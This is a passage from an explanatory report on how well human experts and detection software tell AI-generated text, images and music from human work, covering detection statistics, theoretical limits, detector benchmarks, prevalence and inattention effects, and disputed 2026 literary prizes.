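| Playground v2 | 83% | 1.17 |
| Kolors | 87% | 1.34 |

People detected fewer images from higher-ranked generators. Release date was a much weaker predictor of detection. Playground v2.5 was harder to spot than its predecessor, Playground v2, but Kolors, which is newer than both, was the easiest of all to spot. Detection rates for FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.1-schnell, which belong to the same model family, differed by 45 percentage points.

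*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a paper on synthetic legal evidence, cites this experiment as showing that detection declines for more advanced models. That is fair if "advanced" means highly ranked. But each generator contributed only five images, and the images varied so much that Högemann and colleagues estimate their 5,200 answers carry about as much information as 197 independent ones. Only FLUX.1-dev differed reliably from any other generator.

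People were also almost as confident about FLUX.1-dev images as about the other images, and the more confident they were, the more likely they were to be wrong. As with the webcam-style faces in Gauthier's experiment, they may have seen a difference but drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*, 32 gastroenterologists recognized every image from CycleGAN, the older method, as synthetic, but only 23% of those from a diffusion model. They also called 13% of real images synthetic, which puts their d′ well above 3 for CycleGAN and at about 0.4 for the diffusion model. This is the largest drop any study of experts has measured between an older and a newer method, but it is based on only four images from each.

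Wang and colleagues used many more images, but both of their generators were current. Radiologists caught fewer fakes by GPT-image-2 than by Google's Gemini model, both when the generators worked from written descriptions (48.7% against 63.5%) and when they altered a real X-ray (30.2% against 37.8%). The method mattered more than the generator. Switching from Gemini to GPT-image-2 lowered d′ by at most 0.4, while starting from a real X-ray instead of a description lowered it by 0.5 for GPT-image-2 and 0.7 for Gemini. Experts could therefore catch fewer fakes even without new models, if forgers learned to use the existing ones better.

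### A year of growing suspicion on Reddit

The only long record of detection over time comes from r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community whose members judge whether pictures, videos and recordings are real. In some posts, the submitter already knows the answer and challenges the others to guess. Twelve hours later, a program prompts the submitter for the answer and publishes it with a score for how strongly the commenters leaned toward AI.

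*Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) analyzed 285 such posts from May 2025 to April 2026. The community judged 72.3% of them correctly. It caught 95 of 119 AI items and wrongly flagged 55 of 166 real ones, which gives a d′ of 1.27 and a criterion of −0.20, a slight bias toward answering "AI".

Over the year, members became more suspicious of both AI and real items. Commenters' average leaning toward a verdict of AI rose by 1.6 percentage points a month on AI items and 1.3 points on real ones, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.78). The community wrongly flagged more real items over time (p = 0.007) and probably caught more AI items too (p = 0.056).

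When hits and false alarms rise together, the most likely explanation is a shift in criterion, meaning how readily people label work as machine-generated. Elmas's monthly trends imply that the hit rate rose from about 66% to 89% over the period and the false-alarm rate from about 18% to 53%. The criterion would then have fallen from about 0.3 to −0.7, while d′, which measures the ability to tell machine work from human work, would have barely changed, from 1.3 to about 1.2.

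Elmas writes in the introduction that accuracy "declines over the study period", but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). Even a real decline would not necessarily mean that members had become worse at telling AI items from real ones. Real items outnumbered AI items in the sample, so if members grew more suspicious, they would wrongly flag more additional real items than they would catch additional AI items. With the rates above, accuracy would fall from about 75% to 65% while sensitivity stayed nearly the same.

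The results also don't prove that sensitivity was stable. With so few posts, the margin of error on the change in d′ over the year is about ±1.1, so the community could have lost most of its ability without the statistics showing it.

Elmas also lists possible causes for the trend, including better generators, changing habits in the community and a different mix of posts. The posts don't record which generator made each item. Because members read one another's comments, the result reflects group discussion and may not resemble a single expert's judgment.

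### Better generators against more familiar judges

Detection gets harder when generators improve or people use them more skillfully, and easier as judges become familiar with AI output. Researchers have measured the first two effects several times, but the evidence for familiarity comes mostly from comparing different people at one time. Zaitsu and colleagues cite a study of editorial board members that found those who had used language models were better at identifying AI essays. In the music experiment, people who already knew about AI music had about 2.4 times the odds of a correct answer. Those who had played an instrument for over ten years had about 3.5 times the odds of those with less than a year's practice.

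However, Högemann and colleagues found no clear benefit from using AI tools, which fits the earlier evidence that use alone isn't enough. People who see more AI content may also become more suspicious without getting better at recognizing it, as seems to have happened on Reddit.

No study has tested whether experts today are better at spotting an old model's work than experts were when the model was new. Researchers could cheaply give Clark and colleagues' GPT-3 passages to a new group of crowd workers, who might well exceed the original group's 49.9% accuracy. The same experiment with doctors or editors would show how much people in those professions have improved at detection.

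A company can replace a model overnight, but readers may need months to learn the new model's habits. Detection accuracy could therefore drop after each major release and then partly recover, so a study's result would depend on when it was run. Russell's judges read text from o1-pro soon after its release, which may be why one of the five failed so badly on it, although the other four coped.

### Evidence for text, images, music and code

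Ordinary readers have clearly found text from some newer models harder to detect than text from older ones. But their scores were already low, and once d′ is close to zero, they have little ability left to lose. Skilled readers like Russell's have the most ability to lose, but the data on them end with models from 2024. No study has compared successive language models using the same subject experts as judges, so claims that peer reviewers are getting worse at detection have no direct support.

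The evidence that experts' ability is declining is somewhat stronger for images, because the gastroenterologists did much worse with the newer method. Repeating the comparison with more images and with successive versions of the same generator would make it more convincing. For the radiologists, technique made a large difference within a single generation of models, which may matter as much to a hospital or journal as the next model.

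For music, the existing data can't show a trend. The Suno songs came from posts between July 2023 and February 2025, but listeners heard only 15 of them, too few to divide by date or version.

Researchers do not seem to have tested whether programmers detect code from newer models as well as code from older ones. They have concentrated on software detectors instead. In *Whitespaces Don't Lie*, Nirob (2026) used measurable features of style and structure to distinguish human from AI code in 600,000 samples, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.995. The code evidently contained strong clues to its source, but it is unknown whether an experienced programmer would notice them.

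## Could machine-made work become impossible for anyone to detect?

People can fail to detect machine-made work because it contains no evidence of its source, or because they overlook or misread the evidence it does contain. The still photos of faces in the University of Florida experiment contained such evidence, since software could sort them while people could only guess. Training, practice and better tools can help people use this evidence, but they can't help if there is none. Researchers can't tell from human scores alone which reason applies, so they have also used mathematics and software to study the question.

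### The best that any judge could do

For every possible text, there is some probability that a person would write it and some probability that a given model would. Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart these two sets of probabilities are:

TV = ½ × the sum, over all possible texts, of |P(machine writes it) − P(human writes it)|

Total variation distance (TV) is 0 if people and the model produce every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both. For example, suppose there were only three possible essays, which a model writes 60%, 30% and 10% of the time and people write 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. The differences are 40, 0 and 40 percentage points, and TV is half their sum, or 0.4.

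No person or program can do better than a judge who knows all these probabilities and always names the more likely source. When half the texts are machine-made, even that judge gets ½(1 − TV) of all the texts wrong, as Schnell (2026) explains in *Who Wrote This?*. In the world of three essays, that is 30%.

Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a similar limit for the area under the ROC curve:

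area ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

The formula follows from a simpler limit, which *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) also describes. A judge's hit rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most TV. If a judge wrongly flags a share F of human texts, the hit rate can be at most F + TV or 1, whichever is smaller. The right-hand side of the formula is the area under the line that plots this maximum against F.

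| TV | Largest possible area under the ROC curve | Highest accuracy when half the texts are machine-made |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 55% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% |

With a TV of 0.1, a judge who wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 11% of machine-made ones.

A judge's results also give us a lower bound on TV. If the hit rate is 50 percentage points above the false-alarm rate, TV must be at least 0.5, apart from sampling error. The majority vote of Russell's five frequent users was almost perfect, so TV for those articles was close to 1. We learn much less from a judge's failure. The urologists in Hack's study flagged Claude's abstracts just 2.4 percentage points more often than the human ones, so TV was at least 0.02 but could have been far higher.

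Sadasivan's limit doesn't imply that detection will get harder unless TV, the statistical distance between human and machine text, shrinks as models improve. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) assumes that it will and concludes that detection is "a transient phenomenon", because developers train models to reproduce human writing. But companies also train chatbots to follow instructions and please users, which can make their style less like ordinary human prose.

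Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. This suggests that the leading models are not all converging on human writing, since that should also make them hard to tell apart. Opus 5.5 did much worse with texts from eight other developers' models, partly because it confused those models with the leading ones. For instance, it usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude, perhaps because some developers train their models on other companies' output.

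### Why more text helps

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty et al., 2023) replied to Sadasivan by showing that small differences add up when a judge sees more text. For a given level of accuracy, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/TV², so a TV one tenth as large requires about a hundred times as many samples.

Suppose a phrase appears in 55% of a model's texts and 45% of human ones. A judge who relies on it will be right about a single text 55% of the time. If the judge has 100 texts and knows they all came from the same source, counting how many contain the phrase gives the right answer about 84% of the time. With 400 texts, this rises to about 98%.

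Schnell points out that these two results don't contradict each other. Sadasivan's concerns a fixed amount of text, while Chakraborty's concerns a growing amount in which the difference persists. The practical question is whether more text is available. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) contrasts a suspected social media bot, which an investigator can prompt repeatedly, with a student who hands in one essay.

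A longer essay is also less useful than the theory implies, because Chakraborty's result assumes independent samples, and sentences by one author are not independent. If a student likes a phrase that models also like, reading more of that student's work only repeats the misleading clue. Human-like passages in a machine's text weaken the evidence further. According to the theoretical analysis in *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025), a text that is half human-like needs to be about four times as long to guarantee the same accuracy.

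Very short texts are hard to classify in practice too. Jabarian and Imas audited three commercial detectors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. All three were less accurate on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth.

Both proofs also treat "human writing" as a single set of probabilities, although a novelist and a student writing in a second language produce very different texts. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues, who gave seven software detectors 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of them as machine-written. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%, although a machine had now contributed to the writing. The detectors had picked up predictable wording, a real property of machine text that second-language writing shares. TV can therefore be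 high for one group of writers and low for another, and has to be measured.

### What software can still find

If software can detect machine-made text, the text must contain evidence of its origin, even if no person can see it. Desai and colleagues tested 72 AI models released between July 2024 and November 2026. They gave each model one text at a time and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. Ten of the models judged the full collection, and the main results cover 36,427 texts, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews.

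Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones, a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. Pangram 4.1, a specialized detector, also caught 97%. Taken at face value, these results imply that the total variation distance (TV) between the human and AI texts in this collection is at least 0.97.

All 72 models judged the same sample of 860 texts. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) identified the source of the prose correctly 55% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2 (2025) and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026). GPT-4o was therefore nearly guessing about texts that contained plenty of evidence of their source. Among the 61 models with a score for general capability, that score correlated strongly with detection accuracy (r = 0.94).

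This correlation shows that better models detect machine-written text more accurately, but every model judged the same collection, so it doesn't show that detectors are keeping up with new generators. Some detectors may also have seen the texts in training, although accuracy was at most 3.4% lower on 200 stories that people or models wrote after the detectors' training ended.

*IDEALENS* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector, IdeaLens, on stories by older and newer models. IdeaLens reduces a text to an outline and judges whether a person or an AI came up with the ideas, ignoring the wording. It detected 97% of stories by five older models, but only 51% to 79% of stories by four models released after the team had collected the detector's training data. The team ran three other detectors on the same stories, including ProseLens, its own detector of AI wording, and EditLens,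 an earlier detector that anyone can download.

| Stories by | Pangram 4 | ProseLens | IdeaLens | EditLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 99% | 79% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 83% | 63% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99% | 41% | 51% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99% | 17% | 51% | 0% |

Pangram caught almost all of these stories, but a researcher who had only EditLens might have concluded that nobody could detect them. Part of the gap arose because EditLens used one threshold for every kind of writing. With a threshold chosen for stories, it caught 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol's but still only 7% of Claude Fable 5.1's.

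### Mathematics and imitated style

Pangram did much worse on mathematics. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) took papers written before ChatGPT, removed one proof or paragraph from each, and had a model that could read the rest of the paper fill the gap in the original style. When the passages came from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the newest models in the study, Pangram 4 labeled between 8% and 25% of them as AI or as a mixture of human and AI writing. Pangram had excluded mathematical prompts from its own evaluation.

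SnapJudge, the detector that Huang and colleagues built, processes an image of the page, so it can use how an author lays out formulas. It had caught 78% of proofs by earlier leading models but did far worse on proofs by the two new models. The researchers then retrained it with 1,150 passages by the new models, which made up about 1.5% of its training data.

| Passages by | SnapJudge before retraining | SnapJudge after retraining | Pangram 4 |
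|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, proofs | 20% | 75% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, proofs | 43% | 59% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Astra, prose | 22% | 64% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, prose | 27% | 60% | 22% |

Each figure is based on about 100 passages, so it could be off by up to ten points. SnapJudge flagged none of the human passages in this test, before or after retraining. The improvement shows that the new models' passages still contained evidence that the detector hadn't yet learned to use.

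Pangram misses some machine-written text because it is set to avoid false alarms. It caught 32% of the earlier models' proofs using its own labels, and 66% when Huang and colleagues lowered its threshold to allow one false alarm per thousand human passages.

Mathematical writing also gives an author fewer choices than a story does, because a proof has to get from the assumptions to the conclusion, usually in conventional phrases. Detection got worse as the share of formulas rose. But formulas still contain some evidence of machine authorship, since one of the team's detectors did much worse when the researchers deleted them or replaced them with placeholders. The detectors caught correct AI-generated proofs almost as often as incorrect ones, so mistakes made little difference.

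The research group Epoch AI found a similar difference between genres when it tested models' imitations of writers' styles. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words each, written before 2022 by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read five passages by an author and wrote a new one in the same style. Each model then wrote on the same topic from a prompt of a few words, with no author to imitate.

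The three commercial detectors missed at most 1% of the texts from short prompts. They missed more of the imitations, especially in science:

| Share of imitations missed | Fiction | Blogs | Science | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 1% | 4% | 25% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 2% | 6% | 24% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 5% | 19% | 29% | 18% |

All the passages were about the same length, so length can't explain the gap between fiction and science. Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's scientific imitations but only 12% of Claude's, though each figure comes from 33 passages. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's overall miss rate from 10% to 6%.

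These studies help explain why Desai and colleagues got such good results. Their machine texts averaged about 750 words, and many resembled Epoch AI's short-prompt texts more than its imitations. Pangram has ties to much of this research. Emi, who works there, co-wrote Desai's paper. Rajendhran and colleagues trained IdeaLens on Pangram's labels and received credits from the company. Huang's team received $5,000 worth of credits, but its results are mostly unfavorable to Pangram.

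### Training a model on one author

Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on chosen texts, disguises its writing better than giving it five passages to imitate. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI-generated excerpts with excerpts by writers trained in creative writing master's programs. Each excerpt had up to 450 words and imitated one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro first worked from instructions and examples. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors, at a median cost of $81 per author.

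Twenty-eight readers with creative-writing training and 516 other college-educated readers saw pairs of excerpts, one human-written and one AI-generated, without knowing which was which. They chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written. The paper reports these choices mainly as odds ratios, which correspond to the percentages below.

| | AI with instructions | AI fine-tuned on the author |
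|---|---|---|
| Pangram flagged the AI excerpt | 97% | 3% |
| GPTZero flagged the AI excerpt | 91% | 0% |
| Trained readers preferred its style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained readers preferred its quality | 27% | 58% |
| Other readers preferred its style | 51% | 80% |
| Other readers preferred its quality | 57% | 70% |

Before fine-tuning, the trained readers tended to reject the excerpts that the detection software Pangram rated most likely to be machine-generated, and clichés explained part of this correlation. Fine-tuning removed much of what both the readers and the software had been responding to.

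However, nobody asked the readers which excerpt came from a machine, so the study measured preference, not detection. The excerpts still differed. Trained readers found the fine-tuned model's style closer to the author's 74% of the time, so a reader who knew that the machine was usually the better imitator could have identified its excerpt just as often. By Sadasivan's formula, that requires a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.28.

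The human excerpts were also imitations, so the study didn't test whether a fine-tuned model's writing can be told from Han Kang's own, which could be much harder. Chakrabarty and colleagues also didn't retrain a detector on the fine-tuned excerpts, which might have recovered some of the lost accuracy, as it did for SnapJudge. Pangram's 3% result shows that fine-tuning defeats a detector built for ordinary AI writing, but the excerpts may still contain signs that a retrained detector could find.

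### When "machine-made" has no yes-or-no answer

In August 2026, Pangram labeled a *Wall Street Journal* article by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI". According to Rajendhran and colleagues, the newspaper's opinion editor defended the article by saying that its argument was Druckenmiller's own. The label and the defense could both be right, because the label concerned only the article's wording.

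Desai and colleagues distinguish who decided what to say from who chose the words. Either can be a human or a machine, which gives four combinations, and a detector can be right about one part and wrong about the other. Rajendhran and colleagues tested this by giving models increasingly detailed plans taken from human articles. When the model received only a topic, IdeaLens classified 95% of the resulting texts as AI-generated. When it received a full outline and didn't need to add anything, the figure was 7%. Pangram 4 flagged at least 92% at every level of detail, because a machine had always written the words.

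In the reverse case, 17 computer scientists wrote 50 stories from outlines of AI-generated ones, without seeing the originals. IdeaLens flagged 68% of their stories and Pangram flagged 8%. With only 50 stories, the true rate for IdeaLens could be from 54% to 79%. Many of the stories IdeaLens classified as human-written contained events or details the writers had added.

Editing makes the boundary even less clear. In one dataset that Desai and colleagues used, the lightest AI edit changed only 2% of the words in a typical text, yet they counted the result as AI prose. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only when the editing exceeds a threshold. Because the definitions differ, the researchers didn't score Pangram on such texts. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the prose as AI in 81% of texts with human ideas and AI wording, compared with 97% of fully AI-generated texts.

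Some conferences let peer reviewers polish their reports with AI but not generate them, so detectors need to tell the two apart. Huang and colleagues tested SnapJudge on human reviews that AI had polished and on reviews that AI had written. In the harder half of the test, when they set the detector to flag no more than 1% of polished reviews, it caught only 12% of the AI-written ones. They then trained a version on examples of polished text as a separate category. That version recognized 97% of the AI-written reviews and mislabeled only 0.4% of the polished ones. The reviews therefore contained enough evidence to distinguish the two kinds, but the original detector had not been trained to do so.

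Hit rates and false-alarm rates mean little until someone defines what counts as machine-made. If a journal allows AI polishing but an experimenter counts polished papers as machine-made, a reviewer who correctly applies the journal's rule will score badly in the experiment.

### Who has reached the limit, and where

Software can still detect nearly all prose of several hundred words that a model writes from an ordinary prompt, with almost no false alarms. This includes stories by several of the leading models of 2026. Ordinary readers who score near chance on similar prose are therefore usually missing evidence that is in the text. Doctors judging abstracts may be missing it too, but abstracts are short and conventional, so they may also contain less evidence. Frequent users of AI were far from their limit with the models of 2024, and nobody has tested them on the current ones.

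Detection software does best on fiction, unless someone has fine-tuned the model on an author's books, and does worse on scientific writing. Passages under 50 words may contain too little evidence. The comparison between experts and software is less one-sided for images than for text, since the best radiologist in Tordjman's study did better than the best AI model.

A detector that still failed after extensive training on a new model's output would be a better sign that the evidence was disappearing. Huang and colleagues retrained a detector that reads LaTeX, the code in which mathematicians write papers, and its hit rate on Claude Opus 5.5's prose barely moved, from 41.5% to 42.0%. But SnapJudge, looking at images of prose from the same test, improved from 27% to 60%, so the limit was in the LaTeX detector.

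## Do experts notice when nobody has told them to look?

In almost all of these experiments, the judges knew they were looking for machine-made work. Editors and examiners usually read for other purposes and may see few machine-made texts, so laboratory accuracy probably overstates how much the same people would catch in their ordinary work.

### When targets are rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed significantly more tools when 2% of the images contained one than when half did, according to Wolfe's review *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. They also raised fewer false alarms, so at least part of the increase in misses came from requiring stronger evidence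 before reporting a tool. In later work, people required weaker evidence when targets were very common.

Radiologists show the same effect. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening workload. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, they missed less than half as many.

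It makes sense to demand stronger evidence of something rare. But Cox (2026) explains in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that people also stop searching for it sooner, so they collect less evidence. A reviewer who hasn't seen a machine-written paper for months might notice one odd phrase and not look for a second.

Some of the effect may come from haste. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many of the misses disappear when people can correct their answers. Editors can usually go back to a manuscript, so they may be less affected than volunteers in a laboratory. However, the mammography result came from ordinary clinical work.

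Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies, most with little success. The one that seemed to help was a burst of practice with many targets and full feedback just before people searched for rare ones. Similar practice might help peer reviewers, though a remedy for luggage screening may not work for prose.

### The gorilla in the lung scan

Radiologists who screen for cancer know what they are looking for, but people whose attention is on something else can miss an object in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In a 2013 study, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five patients' lung scans for small white nodules. They had added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of a typical nodule, to the last scan.

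Twenty of 24 radiologists did not see a gorilla inserted into the scans they were reading, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The (Really Scary) Invisible Gorilla*. The radiologists scrolled past it more than four times on average, and eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked straight at it. All of them saw it when the researchers showed them the image again.

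One reader commented on that article that the gorilla had low contrast and faded in and out, and that radiologists would have noticed a white one far more often. This is a fair criticism of the 83% figure, but radiologists overlook medical findings too. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* notes that finding one abnormality can make them less likely to notice others. Similarly, a peer reviewer who has just found a serious statistical error may pay less attention to the prose.

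None of the untrained volunteers in the study saw the gorilla, so expertise seems to have helped a little. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, a later study, found that expertise can also make this kind of blindness worse. Both results are plausible, because experts have more attention to spare but have also learned to ignore what doesn't matter for their task.

Seven of the 17 radiologists in Tordjman's study suspected that some X-rays were AI-generated before anyone mentioned it, a higher share than four of 24, but half of the X-rays they saw were fake. A radiologist who saw a single fake in a normal day's work would have much less reason to be suspicious.

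### Readers without a warning

Most people don't consider that a personal message might be AI-generated. In *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written*, Molnar describes research with Jiaqi Zhu in which more than 1,300 Americans read AI-generated messages, such as an emailed apology. The researchers told some readers that a person had written the message, others that AI had, and others that it could be either. They told a fourth group nothing, as in everyday life, and those readers generally assumed that the writer was human.

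People who used AI heavily were no more suspicious by default than people who didn't use it. Russell's frequent users were excellent at identifying AI-generated text when asked, but familiarity with AI apparently doesn't lead people to check unprompted. However, the participants in the study of default suspicion were ordinary readers, and every message they saw was AI-generated, so it measured what people assume rather than how well they can detect AI text.

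People asked about AI after a conversation do poorly as well. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), participants chatted in small groups that could include undisclosed AI teammates, then judged who had been human. They identified 38% of the AI teammates as AI, with a d′ of 0.12, not reliably above zero. Yet they rated the AI teammates slightly lower for humanness, at an average of 5.10 compared with 5.40 for people. They seem to have sensed a small difference, but it did little to help them identify the AI. The study did not compare them with people warned in advance, so it doesn't show how much a warning would have helped.

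Once people start to think about AI, they often suspect it where there is none. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), between 61% and 66% of participants believed that an AI had taken part in their online discussion, including 61% of those whose discussions included only people.

People can also suspect AI without a researcher asking about it. *Are you an AI?* (2026) found that clients suspected AI in 0.8% of crisis-counseling chats in June 2024 and 2.6% in March 2025. Clients tended to become suspicious when replies were slow, repetitive or impersonal, or when the counselor didn't answer a question directly. A human counselor handling several chats with a standard script can easily do all of these things, so the frustrating conversations that clients were reacting to are poor evidence of whether a machine is involved.

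When machine-learning experts in *LLM or Human?* (2026) were unsure who had written a research abstract, they shifted their attention from its scientific merit to signs of AI, such as robotic phrasing or the word "delve". A journal that warns its reviewers about AI may therefore catch more machine-written papers but get less careful reviews of the science.

### AI answers in real examinations

For *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) submitted work written entirely by AI to five modules across all years of a psychology degree at the University of Reading. The markers missed 94% of it and, on average, gave it grades half a grade boundary higher than those of real students.

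The markers at Reading caught 6% of AI texts, while Fiedler and Döpke's German lecturers caught 57%. But the lecturers also wrongly flagged 36% of human texts, and no university could accuse a third of its honest students. If the lecturers had kept the same sensitivity (d′ = 0.53) but accused only 2% of honest students, they would have caught about 6% of the AI texts, as the Reading markers did.

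The match may be a coincidence, since the two studies used different texts and different markers. Still, it means the Reading result doesn't prove the markers were inattentive. They may have had suspicions they considered too weak to report.

Scarfe and colleagues' test is now mainly of historical interest, because both models and markers have changed. Molnar says in PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages* that detecting AI has become part of the job for most instructors, and that some may see it in entirely human writing. If the test were repeated today, the markers might well report more AI submissions and accuse more innocent students.

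Examiners who meet the author have evidence that judges in a laboratory lack. Jarrel de Matas of the University of Texas Medical Branch recently judged case reports that medical residents presented in person. Some of the presentations fell short of the written reports, de Matas says in Global Voices' *The serpent in the code*. Such a gap gives an examiner a reason to ask questions, though it doesn't prove that a resident used AI.

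### The 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize

Judges of literary prizes also read for quality. A dispute in 2026 showed how hard it can be to establish afterwards who wrote a story. The Commonwealth Short Story Prize received 7,806 entries, which readers and judges cut to 200, then 25, then five regional winners, according to The Free Press (2026). The judges praised the Caribbean winner, "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, for its "lyrical precision" and restrained voice.

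On May 18, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania who studies AI, wrote on Bluesky that the story looked "100% AI generated". Other readers pointed to its dashes, about 28 in 3,385 words, and its repeated "not this, but that" descriptions. Jenna Russell, who led the study of frequent users and now works at Pangram, said that three of the five winning stories seemed partly or wholly AI-generated, according to Scroll.in. The literary magazine Granta, which had published the winners, ran Nazir's story through Claude, which responded that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human".

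Nazir and the other accused winners denied the accusation. Nazir argued that detectors often mistake polished human prose for AI writing. He also told the Observer that chronic health conditions keep him from typing for long at a desk, so he dictates his stories and does little editing at the keyboard.

The evidence from the text was inconclusive. The scholar James O'Sullivan recognized several traits of machine-generated prose in the story, including aphorisms with little meaning and deliberately strange pairings of verbs and nouns. But he accepted that Nazir might have written it, since people also write formulaic fiction. Other writers attacked the story's quality, which doesn't show whether a machine wrote it.

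The Pangram results are harder to weigh. If the software's mistakes are rare and unrelated to one another, it is unlikely to be wrong about three stories out of five. But the same panel chose all five, perhaps for similar qualities, so the mistakes could be related. The critic Lina Abushouk argues that literary expectations of postcolonial fiction have become so standardized that a model can reproduce them. A human story that met those expectations might then resemble a model's. Russell found that no stories from before 2025 appeared to be AI-generated, which counts against this explanation but didn't test how well the software handles stories composed the way Nazir describes. Claude's answer adds little because its false-alarm rate for fiction of this kind is unknown.

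The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, had not used detection software during the judging. Its director-general explained in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (Farook, 2026) that giving unpublished stories to such software would raise concerns about consent and ownership. Farook wrote that the prize had to "operate on the principle of trust" until a reliable method existed.

The foundation then spent a month investigating, again without AI tools. Its staff talked to all the regional winners about how they had written their stories, and examined drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. On June 22, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (Farook, 2026) announced that the foundation had consulted the judges and was satisfied that the winners had not used AI to write the stories. Nazir won the overall prize on June 30. Louise Doughty, who chaired the judges, called his story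 original and "deeply moving" (Repeating Islands, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*, 2026). Granta, citing its editorial integrity, ended its partnership with the prize.

At least seven people had read each winning story before the accusations, but that doesn't show that experts fail to notice AI writing. If the foundation is right, there was no AI writing to notice, and the accusers and the software were wrong. Skeptics would say the judges missed three machine-written stories. The foundation's statement describes the drafts and notes only in general terms, so outsiders can't check its conclusion. But the foundation had evidence that wasn't available to the critics or the software.

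A similar dispute followed in October over the Caine Prize for African Writing. The Atlantic reported that Pangram had flagged almost all of the winning story, by the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, but none of the 25 previous winners. Kundizeza denied using AI. Investigators interviewed those involved, studied drafts and timestamps, and found that Kundizeza had worked on the story for 27 hours. Kundizeza kept the award, according to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026). The organizers of France's Prix Goncourt, by contrast, dropped a novel from their longlist after an investigation, although its author also denied using AI.

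NPR reports that all the authors accused in these disputes were nonwhite. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, considers the accusations racist. Bias could come from the software or from people's choice of which stories to test. NPR notes that most studies of Pangram have found no false positives for non-native English writing. But even an unbiased detector would lead to disproportionate accusations if people mainly used it to check certain authors.

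To resolve their disputes, the Commonwealth and Caine prizes relied on records of how the authors had worked, which readers of the finished stories never see. Neither expert reading nor software settled either dispute. The records did not convince everyone, and Kundizeza says some people still trust the Pangram score.

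## If experts cannot tell who made the work, can they still tell whether it is right?

A reviewer who can't tell whether a doctor or a chatbot typed a dose might still catch a tenfold overdose, because it is dangerous either way. Authorship matters in itself for a literary prize, but a hospital mainly needs to know whether a dose is right, and a mathematics journal whether a lemma is true.

### Different clues and different knowledge

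Experts identify machine-generated work largely by its style, which changes from one model to the next. To find errors, they compare the work with something outside it, such as a dosing table, a patient's records or the rules of logic, which don't change with the model. Tordjman's radiologists, for instance, diagnosed real and fake X-rays equally well. Subject expertise should also help more with finding errors than with identifying the source, since a layperson may guess that a chatbot wrote a prescription but cannot tell that the dose is too high.

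In practice, though, reviewers rarely check every line against an outside standard. They look for signs of care and concentrate on the parts that seem weak. Polish used to be a fairly good sign of care, because someone who wrote a clear, tidy report had often checked the figures too. But a model writes just as fluently when its figures are wrong, so a reviewer who relies on polish could misjudge both who wrote the report and whether it is right. Evidence for this is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent, assured language earns more trust than the content deserves, but found no study that tested this directly.

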